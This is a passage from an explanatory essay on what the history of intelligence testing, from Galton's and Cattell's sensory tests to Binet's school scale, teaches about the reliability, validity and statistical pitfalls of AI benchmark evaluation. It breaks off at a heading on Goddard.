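# Lessons from the history of intelligence testing for AI evaluation

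## What intelligence tests and AI benchmarks have in common

An intelligence test is a set of short problems, given to everyone under the same conditions, that psychologists use to draw conclusions about a person's mental ability. The English scientist Francis Galton began measuring the eyesight, hearing and reaction times of paying visitors in London in 1884, and Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first modern intelligence test in Paris in 1905. Schools, armies, employers and clinics have relied on such scores ever since. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, now mostly large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text). In both cases, testers use answers to a limited set of questions to infer what the person or system can do elsewhere. Psychologists have argued over that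 inference for about 140 years, and people who test AI systems now face many of the same arguments.

### The vocabulary of testing

An item is a single question or task. The raw score is usually the number of correct answers, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body. A raw score means little unless one knows how other people did, since 31 out of 40 is poor on an easy test and excellent on a hard one.

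The mean is the average of a group's scores, and the standard deviation is a typical distance from that average. Suppose five people score 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The mean is 7. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, and the square root of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2. The person who scored 10 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and we can compare that with how far the same person is from the mean on a much longer or shorter test.

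Correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures go together. Take each person's standing on both measures in standard deviations, multiply the two, and average the products over everyone. The result runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (each measure fixes the other exactly). Imagine a college that gives an entrance test and a year later records grades with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, both measures following the usual bell curve:

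| | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected grade of a student one standard deviation above the mean on the test | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| Typical scatter of real grades around the prediction | 10 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Of 100 students in the top half on the test, how many reach the top half in grades | 50 | 56 | 70 |

When r is 0.2, the test is almost no help in predicting how any one student will do, though a college that admits thousands might still benefit from using it. When r is 0.6, the test is a good predictor by the standards of psychology, but it still misplaces 30 of the 100 students. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is 4% for an r of 0.2 and 36% for an r of 0.6.

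The grades in this example are the criterion, the outcome outside the test that a score is supposed to predict. A test's predictive validity is its correlation with a criterion measured later. Its reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers estimate reliability by giving the same people the test twice, or by comparing scores on one half of the items with scores on the other half. If a test is unreliable, much of its score is noise, so it cannot correlate strongly with anything. A test can also be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

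A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity concerns whether evidence and theory support interpreting the test score as a measure of that attribute. Psychologists did not formally set out this concept until the 1950s. The norm group is the sample of people whose results determine what counts as an average or high score.

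### How people build and score each kind of test

Developers of an intelligence test start with a construct and a population, such as reasoning among English-speaking adults. They write items that should draw on the construct, try them on a small sample to catch unclear instructions and bad time limits, and then run a larger field test. Next they check whether the items correlate as the theory predicts, usually with factor analysis, which condenses many correlated measures into a few underlying dimensions, or factors. They replace weak items and repeat the process. When the set is stable, the publisher gives it to a norm group and fixes the instructions so that every examiner runs the test in the same way.

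Pearson normed the current Wechsler adult scale, a widely used individual test, in 2023–2024 on a sample that matched the census on five demographic variables, according to its *WAIS-5 overview brochure*. An examiner needs about 45 minutes to give the seven subtests used to calculate the overall IQ. The examiner adds up the points and looks up where the totals fall among people of the same age. Pearson has rescaled those standings to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average for the person's age group.

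Benchmark builders follow a looser routine. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They describe each benchmark in terms of a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. Many benchmarks got their items in several ways. Of the 445, 43% included items that the builders wrote by hand, 43% reused data from older benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31% included items generated by a language model. For 12%, the builders took all their items from datasets that were readily available.

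Bean and colleagues illustrate the effect of this kind of convenience with AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle awkward numbers.

Scoring a benchmark is comparatively simple. Researchers give the items to the model, collect the answers and report the percentage correct. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 81% used exact matching at least in part, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Psychologists who publish an intelligence test are expected to include an estimate of its error.

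| | Intelligence test | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | People from a population that the builders defined beforehand | Whatever models exist at the time |
| Items | Written to fit a construct, then tried out and culled | Handwritten, borrowed from exams and older benchmarks, or generated by a model |
| Conditions | One fixed set of instructions and time limits | Prompts, tools and settings (the elicitation) that the evaluator chooses |
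| Raw score | Points for correct answers | Usually the percentage that matches the key |
| What gives the score meaning | The norm group | Rank among other models, sometimes a human baseline |

The similarities in this table arose independently. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI evaluation grew out of machine learning, where researchers wanted to know which of two competing methods did better on a task. They didn't need a construct or a norm group for that. Both became necessary when one system could attempt almost any task and people began to treat its scores as measures of general ability.

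*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) traces how descriptions of AI benchmarks have changed. Early image collections such as ImageNet were introduced as datasets or databases. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam from 2020, was introduced as a measure of knowledge acquired in training. By 2024, its successor's creators were describing MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", a claim those three benchmarks' own creators had never made.

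### Value choices in both

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, make the fullest case for treating the two kinds of test together. They compare the tests themselves and leave aside whether machines think as people do. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they start from the idea that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes what someone can do and praises them for it. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to decide what deserves that praise, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find this decision being made in three places.

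Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks both depend on someone's choice of tasks. Binet and Simon chose theirs to pick out pupils who had difficulty in school. SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark, averages scores on eight tasks into one number intended to measure progress in general language understanding. Stanford University's HELM included the detection of toxic language, and its developers said they had picked tasks for their social importance. No list of tasks is complete, so somebody has to judge which ones matter. Even a simple average involves such a judgment. MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, by the count of Sühr and colleagues, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average over questions.

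Deciding whether a test is valid involves a similar choice. Defenders of IQ tests point to correlations with schooling, occupation and health, which count as evidence because people care about these outcomes. Machine-learning researchers have often settled for showing that a model does well on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. To show more, they must decide which outside task a benchmark should predict, and for whom.

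Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe path dependence, in which the effects of early choices make those choices harder to reverse. A school that gives fewer resources to low scorers may lower their later scores, which makes the test appear to have been right. In AI, they argue, popular benchmarks steer money and attention towards the designs that already do well on them, chiefly neural networks. Nobody knows how other approaches would have fared with the same investment.

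The argument about task selection is persuasive. The argument about path dependence relies on a counterfactual that nobody can test, and neural networks may simply be better. A score also isn't arbitrary just because values influenced the choice of what to measure. Doctors measure blood pressure because they care about strokes, and this doesn't make the reading less accurate.

### The objection to giving human tests to machines

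Some researchers think the comparison invites a basic mistake. Sühr and colleagues compare giving AI systems intelligence and personality tests, including the IQ tests whose scores people now report for chatbots, to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Test designers calibrated these tests on people, and it is unproven that the answers indicate the same attributes outside that population. The concept being measured may also not apply to AI, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives.

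The objection has a testable form. Psychologists commonly model the answer to an item as

answer = constant + loading × attribute + noise

where the loading expresses how strongly the item reflects the attribute. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the construct in the same way in every group: people with the same level of the attribute should have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. If the loadings differ between two groups, the condition fails, and the same score can mean different things in each.

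Sühr and colleagues checked this on a personality item, "inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the loading was 0.25, or about 6%. The check is rough because they treated repeated runs of a single model as a population, and they had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

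Other results are mixed. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, cite two factor analyses of personality tests in which the models' factors were arbitrary and did not match the human ones. They also cite a study that found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. In *AI Psychometrics* (2026), four older models' answers to questions about accepting new technology generally met the usual criteria of validity. This shows that the answers form an orderly pattern, but models that learned from human text might reproduce such a pattern without holding any attitude to technology.

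The objection is weaker against tests of ability. Personality items have no right answers, but an equation does, and a correct solution counts whatever the system is made of. Inferring a broader ability from the test items is more doubtful. A vocabulary test works as a rough proxy for a child's intelligence because children in similar surroundings meet similar words, and those who learn faster know more of them. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) rejects such proxies for models because a model's designer decides what it is exposed to, so a large vocabulary reflects the designer's choice of text.

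Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are good for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed mostly the same. They add that this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, which is never the case when a model is compared with a person.

Romero and colleagues would still compare AI systems with people, but with a more representative norm group. Most human baselines in AI research come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Romero and colleagues would instead grade each task on a logarithmic scale by the share of the world's population that could do it. In the simplest version, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. This would give "human level" a definite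 meaning. But no one has tested the world's population, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples. The scale therefore depends in part on the kind of system it is supposed to measure.

### AI systems are related, and developers can train them for the test

An intelligence test's norm group consists of many unrelated people, whereas AI systems are few and much more alike. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for a general factor in benchmark scores, and its main analysis uses the 19 models that had results on all five of its benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, so they are not all independent cases.

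In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' errors are. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models also made similar errors even when they had different makers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, all from different companies.

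Differences in model size may affect any statistic computed across models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appeared to be a proxy for model size, a design parameter with no equivalent in people.

Developers can also train a system towards the test. Coaching can raise people's scores too, but a tutor cannot change a pupil as extensively as developers can change a system. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can raise a score even when nobody intends it. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes, a model whose training data covered an IQ test may outscore one that is better at everything else. Kearns also describes deliberate gaming, such as the selective reporting of results on public leaderboards, and cites studies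 in which merely changing the names in an arithmetic problem affected performance.

The same malleability lets evaluators run experiments that psychologists never could. Evaluators can clear a model's memory between tests, repeat a question with the answer options reordered, or give two models identical training before comparing them.

### The cases by date

- **1884–1901:** Galton measures senses and reaction times in London; in New York, James McKeen Cattell's similar tests fail to track students' grades.
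- **1904–1938:** Charles Spearman proposes a general factor behind all mental tests, and Louis Thurstone answers with several separate abilities.
- **1905–1916:** Binet and Simon's test for Paris schools becomes, in Lewis Terman's American version, a measure of innate intelligence.
- **1912–1939:** William Stern divides mental age by actual age, the ratio behind the term IQ according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025); David Wechsler later replaces it with a comparison within age groups.
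- **1917–1918:** The US Army tests about 1.7 million men.
- **1940:** Raymond Cattell publishes a "culture-free" intelligence test.
- **1954–1955:** The American Psychological Association issues the first of the six testing documents listed in Testing Standards' *History of the Standards*; Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out construct validity.
- **1971:** The US Supreme Court decides *Griggs v. Duke Power*, on employment tests.
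- **1972:** Julian Stanley gives a college admission test to young adolescents who had outgrown the tests for their age.
- **1981–1996:** Stephen Jay Gould attacks the general factor as a fiction; an American Psychological Association task force reports on the state of the evidence.
- **1984–1987:** James Flynn documents large rises in IQ scores, first in the United States and then in 14 countries.
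- **1998–2022:** Frank Schmidt and John Hunter sum up 85 years of research on predicting job performance; Paul Sackett and colleagues revise the figures downwards.

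## Galton's and Cattell's sensory and reaction-time tests, 1884 to 1901

The earliest tests of mental ability contained hardly any problems to solve. Galton reasoned in 1883 that everything we know of the world reaches us through the senses, so a person with finer senses has more information to base judgements on and ought to be more intelligent. Psychologists also expected quickness to matter. *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests*, Clark Wissler's 1901 doctoral thesis at Columbia University, describes their reasoning that a reaction is a simple movement and complicated acts consist of many simple movements, so a person who reacts slowly should be slow at everything.

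Galton opened his laboratory at an exhibition in 1884, where he measured visitors' sight, hearing, colour sense, judgement by eye and reaction time, along with their breathing power, strength of squeeze, arm span, height and weight. He paid for the laboratory himself and then carried on at a museum for another six years, as Revelle recounts in *Francis Galton* (2014). Galton already believed that talent ran in families, and he later campaigned for eugenics, the selective breeding of people. When the laboratory opened, he had no good way to check whether visitors with sharper eyesight were also more intelligent. He did not work out his index of correlation until 1888, after studying human height and the size of garden peas. Karl Pearson and others then developed it into the modern correlation coefficient, r.

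James McKeen Cattell took the programme to Columbia, where he used some of Galton's instruments. Each year he and his associates tested 60 to 70 first-year students, and they retested those who remained at the end of their final year. They measured the student's head with callipers and pressed a rubber tip against his thumb until he called it disagreeable. The student matched a note on a one-stringed instrument, reacted five times to a sound, named 100 coloured squares and crossed out the 100 A's on a sheet of 500 capital letters. He also wrote down strings of eight digits and as much as he could remember of a 100-word passage about the value of such tests. The session took about 45 minutes, during which the examiner also noted the shape of the student's nose and ears and guessed how good a student he would be. Cattell's group hoped to learn what makes for success in daily life by comparing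 these records with college results and life histories.

### Wissler's correlations

Wissler calculated correlations using results from about 250 first-year men, some of whom were tested again as seniors, and from some women at Barnard College. There were more than 600 possible pairs of measures, so he first made quick counts to see which pairs might be related. He then calculated the correlation (r) for those pairs and for the most important tests, so his published figures probably overstate how closely the measures were related overall.

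| Measures compared | Students | r |
|---|---|---|
| College standing and reaction time | 227 | −0.02 |
| College standing and crossing out A's | 242 | −0.09 |
| College standing and naming colours | 112 | 0.02 |
| College standing and memory for digits heard | 121 | 0.16 |
| College standing and memory for the passage | 86 | 0.19 |
| College standing and gymnasium grade | 119 | 0.53 |
| Latin and mathematics grades | 228 | 0.58 |
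| Latin and Greek grades | 121 | 0.75 |

Students' gymnasium grades, which depended mainly on attendance, predicted their academic standing far better than any of Cattell's laboratory measurements did.

The laboratory tests also correlated weakly with one another. Reaction time had a correlation of −0.05 with the time taken to cross out the A's. Of the 68 students in the quickest group on reaction time, 15 were also in the quickest group at crossing out the A's, the number expected by chance. Two similar memory tests, for digits heard and digits seen, had a correlation of only 0.39. Wissler also averaged each student's standing across the tests and found no appreciable correlation between that average and college standing.

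He concluded that one could learn nothing from the tests about the general worth of college students or adults, and that the results gave reason to "doubt the existence of such a thing as general ability". He still wanted more testing, especially of children, for whom other researchers had reported somewhat higher correlations. The anthropologist Franz Boas had suggested that those correlations reflected maturity, since a child who is ahead in growth will be ahead in most things. That would explain why, in one series of studies, the differences between "bright" and "dull" pupils faded by the age of 16 or 17.

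Psychologists largely gave up on sensory tests in the following years. Binet, whose early work had found no link between reaction time and class standing, turned to more complex tasks. Later psychologists have been less sure that Wissler's figures were conclusive.

### How noise and selection shrink a correlation

Suppose that every score is the sum of a stable value and some random noise. If the noise in one test has nothing to do with the noise in the other, it doesn't make the two scores rise and fall together. It does widen the spread of both, and r is the shared movement divided by those spreads. Reliability is the stable share of the variance (the squared standard deviation), so noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

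observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Charles Spearman published this result in 1904, three years too late for Wissler to use it. Psychologists call the shrinkage attenuation, and they can correct for it by dividing the observed r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The correction is risky when the reliabilities are low and poorly known. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two measures of how difficult individual training images are for an image classifier. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible.

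Selection has a separate effect. In a room full of people of about the same height, knowing someone's height is of little help in guessing their weight, even though the two are clearly related in the population. If u is the standard deviation in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the whole population, and if the relation is a straight line with even scatter, then

r in the selected group = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

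Imagine that quickness and academic ability really correlate at 0.50. A college measures quickness with a reliability of 0.3 and ability, through grades, with a reliability of 0.8, and it admits students whose spread is 60% of the population's:

| Stage | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| True relation | | 0.50 |
| After noise | 0.50 × √(0.3 × 0.8) | 0.24 |
| After selection as well | 0.6 × 0.245 / √(1 − 0.06 + 0.36 × 0.06) | 0.15 |

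A relation that accounts for a quarter of the variation now accounts for about 2%, and a researcher with a hundred students could easily miss it.

Wissler had considered both matters. He argued that the measurements were precise enough to reveal any strong tendency, because a student's own trials varied less than the students differed from each other. His data only partly support him. A student's first reaction correlated 0.31 with his fifth, and the fourth correlated 0.55 with the fifth, so a single reaction was a poor measure. But Wissler used the average of three to five, and averaging cancels noise. If single trials have a reliability of 0.31, the average of k trials has a reliability of

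k × 0.31 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.31)

which is 0.57 for three trials and 0.69 for five. With those values, the example above would end at 0.21 to 0.23 instead of 0.15. Repeatability within one sitting also says nothing about repeatability from one week to the next, which was probably worse.

Wissler considered it a merit that all his subjects had passed the same entrance examinations, because mixing two different groups can create a correlation that exists in neither. That danger is real, but restricting the sample also removed some of the variation he needed to detect correlations. Selection can't fully explain the low correlations he found, though, since Latin and mathematics grades correlated 0.58 among the same students.

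### Later findings on reaction time

Better evidence came from samples of the general population. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reviews the field and reports on three groups of people from the west of Scotland. Participants took a 65-item test of verbal and numerical reasoning with a ten-minute limit. They also took two reaction-time tests on a small device with a screen and five buttons. For simple reaction time, they pressed one button whenever a zero appeared, 20 times after practice. For four-choice reaction time, they pressed the button that matched whichever of four digits appeared, 40 times.

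In an earlier study of 900 people aged about 56, the reasoning score had a correlation of −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with four-choice reaction time, meaning that quicker people tended to score higher. Among 2,196 people in the three later groups, aged about 30, 50 and 69, the correlations were −0.27 to −0.32 for simple reaction time and −0.44 to −0.53 for four-choice reaction time. The four-choice measure was also more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.92 between two testings, compared with 0.67 for the simple one. The reasoning test had a time limit, so part of the relation may reflect speed at answering test questions.

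Cattell had measured only simple reaction time, which is less strongly related to reasoning than choice reaction time is. Der and Deary also found that the relation between simple reaction time and reasoning was steeper among low scorers, and that few people at any level averaged much under 200 milliseconds. College students mostly score in the range where the relation is flatter, so even a careful experimenter would find little relation among them.

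A rough calculation suggests that Wissler should have expected only a weak correlation between reaction time and grades. Suppose that reasoning scores correlate 0.5 with grades, and that reaction time is related to grades only through reasoning. Leaving out the minus sign, the Scottish figure of 0.31 then implies a correlation of about 0.16 between simple reaction time and grades in the whole population, and about 0.09 among students with 60% of the usual spread. With 227 students, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.07. Wissler's −0.02 is therefore compatible both with no relation and with the weak one that later researchers found.

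Ronald Johnson and colleagues reanalysed Galton's own records in 1985 and found average differences between occupational groups that he had not identified. Occupation is a crude stand-in for ability, and in Victorian Britain it went with large differences in diet and health, so this is weaker support for Galton than the Scottish figures.

Wissler was right that nobody could use these tests to judge an individual student. Even a correlation of −0.49 leaves three-quarters of the variation in reasoning scores unexplained. His doubts about general ability went further than his data allowed, because a near-zero correlation from a noisy measure in a selected group is poor evidence that two things are unrelated.

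### Repeating an AI benchmark

Many published benchmark scores come from a single run. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. A single run is therefore like a single reaction-time measurement in Cattell's tests.

How much scores change between repeated runs varies widely. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools, scored from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M2 had a coding-contest rating of 1832 on its first run and 1503 and 1483 on the next two, on identical problems, while Kimi K2 stayed within 29 points. Results were steadier in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which covers five repeats by each of ten models on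 28 tasks with particle-physics software. The standard deviation of a model's score averaged 1.3 points, and 82.5% of the individual outcomes never changed. Even there, each task is worth about 3.6 points, which is too coarse to rank models that are one or two passes apart.

Part of the variation in LiveMCPBench scores comes from the grading. In every run, another language model writes a new list of key points for each task and judges the work against it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a single score from an AI judge has a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, both now old models. Wissler had the same worry about his examiners. Two instructors recorded average reaction times of 147 and 146 milliseconds, while two advanced students, testing other subjects, recorded 169. He attributed most of the difference to the subjects, but he could not have both pairs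 of examiners time the same reactions. People evaluating AI can send the same answer to a judge as many times as their budget allows.

Repeated tests are also easier to compare with models than with people, because an evaluator can clear a model's memory between attempts so that it gets no practice. When Wissler looked at people who had crossed out A's several times, the first attempt was usually the slowest because they had not yet practiced, and anyone who saw the same sheet again remembered where some of the letters were.

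But running a benchmark many times removes only one source of error. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 12 were too close to separate statistically. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margins of error by 23% at most, because the larger uncertainty came from which 99 problems were on the test. Adding problems reduces that uncertainty, but slowly. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) finds that even a benchmark with 899 questions cannot resolve gaps below about two percentage points, although the order of the top ten models changes little when half the questions are removed.

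In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of AI agents publish a reliability coefficient alongside accuracy. The coefficient compares the variation between tasks with the variation between attempts at the same task. A high value shows that an agent behaves consistently, which is useful to know before relying on it, but doesn't show that the benchmark can distinguish between agents.

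Rewording a question can change a model's score more than rerunning the test. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that the accuracy of eight models on three benchmarks spanned 74.7 points on average across valid phrasings of the same problems. A span depends on its two extremes and grows with the number of phrasings tried, so a typical rewording changes accuracy by much less. Models lost correct answers more often than they gained them, as one would expect if some had learned the original wording. Li and Ni found a case where the prompt's format reversed a ranking. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. Llama's drop disappeared when the researchers presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, so the reversal had little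 to do with knowledge of science.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark that measures consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 elementary prompts for it, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, one original and three close variants. The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on consistency, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

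Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts will get all four right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original prompt only if at least one model in a panel of five had failed it at least once in four tries. The results therefore show that leading models still fail some easy questions, but not how often they fail easy questions in general.

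### Comparing models that are nearly equal

Reliability in the psychologist's sense differs from this kind of consistency because it depends on how much the test-takers differ as well as on the noise. If every model scored exactly 97% on every run, all of them would be dependable, but the benchmark would be useless for comparing them. The 5.4-point scatter on LiveMCPBench is a variance of about 29. If other models vary as much, a single run has a reliability of 100 / (100 + 29), or 0.77, among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 29), or 0.24, which is lower than for a single reaction in Cattell's tests.

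Leading models are often closer than that. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes pairs of models that each got at least 171 of 180 answers right and were one answer apart. Correlations between benchmarks are hard to interpret when scores are this close, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* treats a benchmark as useless for factor analysis once the leading models approach its ceiling. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) kept the spread wide by testing 53 models, with open models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

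A wide spread brings back the problem Wissler was trying to avoid, which is that a third variable such as age can inflate the correlation. When Der and Deary pooled their three age groups, the correlation for four-choice reaction time rose to −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were both slower and lower-scoring. Model size can do the same to correlations between benchmarks. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlate at about +0.5 across models of very different sizes, since larger models tend to be better at both. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.68, so models that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other. Range restriction alone can't explain this reversal, because in the formula it shrinks a correlation but never changes its sign.

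Researchers who study hiring tests can correct for selection when they know how widely scores varied among all applicants, including those who weren't hired. Nobody has defined the equivalent population of AI systems from which today's leading models are a selection, so AI evaluators have no agreed value of u to put into the correction formula.

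## Binet's school test and its conversion into a measure of innate intelligence

Binet developed his replacement for the sensory tests in response to an administrative problem in the Paris schools. In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission, which included Binet, to arrange teaching for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission decided that no school should move a child to a special class without a medical and educational examination, but it did not specify how to conduct one. Binet and Simon, a young physician, set out to develop a method.

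Doctors had no common way to tell degrees of intellectual disability apart. Their terms, from most to least severe, were "idiot", "imbecile" and "feeble-minded". Binet and Simon (1916), in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English collection of their papers, cite an asylum physician who complained that children arrived with contradictory certificates. One child was an "imbecile" on the first certificate, an "idiot" on the second, "feeble-minded" on the third and a "degenerate" on the fourth.

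### The 1905 scale

The first scale had 30 tests, arranged roughly from easiest to hardest. According to Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*, Binet and Simon tried out tests on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. They kept the ones that separated children thought to be backward from the rest. For example:

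- **Test 4:** The examiner shows the child half a bar of chocolate and a block of white wood of similar size, and watches which one the child tries to eat.
- **Test 13:** After asking for a cup, a key and a piece of string that are on the table, the examiner asks for a button that isn't there. Some children hand over the cup again, and others say there is no button.
- **Test 29:** The examiner folds a sheet of paper in four and cuts a triangle out of one edge. The child has to draw how the sheet will look when unfolded.

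The examination lasted at most 20 minutes, or about two minutes per test. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) explains that most of the tests are meant to assess judgment, or good sense, which he considered the core of intelligence. He argued that intelligence does not depend on sharp senses, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. He was more interested in absurd answers than in ordinary mistakes, and marked the absurd ones with an exclamation point.

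Binet also saw a weakness in the older research that correlations alone don't reveal. In his 1909 book *Les idées modernes sur les enfants*, he argued that almost any task will show an average difference between a bright group of pupils and a dull one. Measuring their heads would show a difference, and he was sure that watching how they open a door would too. But the commission had to judge each child individually, after a quarter or half an hour of questions. Binet called this a fearsome judgment because it would affect the child's future.

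### Age levels in 1908 and 1911

In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age, from three to thirteen. According to Minton, a test belonged at the six-year level, for example, if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. They used one test, a picture of a man in a cell, at three levels. Three-year-olds listed what they saw, such as a man and a bed. Seven-year-olds described the man standing on his bed to look out of the window, and twelve-year-olds said that he was a prisoner.

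Binet and Simon checked the levels on 203 Paris schoolchildren. They found 103 at the level for their age, 44 ahead and 56 behind, and only 14 were at least two years ahead or behind. They had chosen only pupils who were making normal progress at school, which helped make the levels look like a very good fit. Binet acknowledged this in 1911, after two school directors had tested pupils without selecting them and found gaps of three years or more. Nearly all the children also came from working-class districts. When a director in the richest part of Paris tested seven or eight pupils, some were four or five years ahead.

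The 1911 revision had five tests at nearly every age level, and each test passed counted for a fifth of a year. Suppose an eight-year-old passes everything up to the six-year level, then two tests at seven, three at eight, two at nine and one at ten. The eight extra passes raise the child's level to 6 + 8/5, or 7.6. Binet warned that the fraction varied from one examination to the next. He and Simon had conceded in 1908 that any such scoring rule was arbitrary and that a different one could give quite different results.

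The test could keep a child out of a special class. Germaine, an eleven-year-old, was about three years behind in her schoolwork, and a school had refused to take her. On the scale she was barely a year behind, so Binet and Simon concluded that her intelligence was normal. Of some 20 pupils whom teachers had proposed for a special class, they sent three back to ordinary schools for the same reason.

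### Binet's limits and his ambitions

Binet set three limits on the scale in 1905. It described only the child's present state. It offered no prognosis, and he left open whether a child's backwardness was inborn or acquired and whether it could be cured. Strictly speaking, it also classified children rather than measuring them. Intellectual qualities cannot be added together the way lengths can, so the scale could show that one child ranked above another but not that the steps between levels were equal.

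He weakened the last of these limits in the same paragraph, writing that for practical purposes the classification was "equivalent to a measure". He also claimed to test "natural intelligence" apart from schooling, and believed he had completely excluded what the child had learned. By 1908 he and Simon were more careful, writing that a result depended on intelligence, learning at home, learning at school, and vocabulary, which came from both home and school. Yet in the same paper they recommended the scale for army recruits and criminal courts, and imagined an ideal city in which everyone works according to known aptitudes. They also described a level of nine or ten years as a barrier that the disabled adults in Paris hospitals could never pass.

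The familiar contrast between a modest Binet and the overreaching Americans who followed him is only partly right. Minton writes that American translators replaced Binet's "mental level" with "mental age", which implied an orderly progression Binet had not intended. But Binet and Simon themselves described children as having the intelligence of a seven-year-old, though they called such expressions a convention.

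Binet did resist the idea that a child's intelligence is fixed. He used "natural" to mean untaught, and an untaught ability can still change. In a passage from 1909 that the website Today in Science History reproduces in English, he attacked recent philosophers who held that intelligence could not be increased, and called for a protest against "this brutal pessimism". According to The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests*, he complained that teachers lost interest in weak pupils because they believed the proverb that stupidity lasts a long time. He had also helped to introduce exercises in attention and self-control, which he called mental orthopaedics, into special classes in Paris. He died in 1911.

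### Goddard at Vineland

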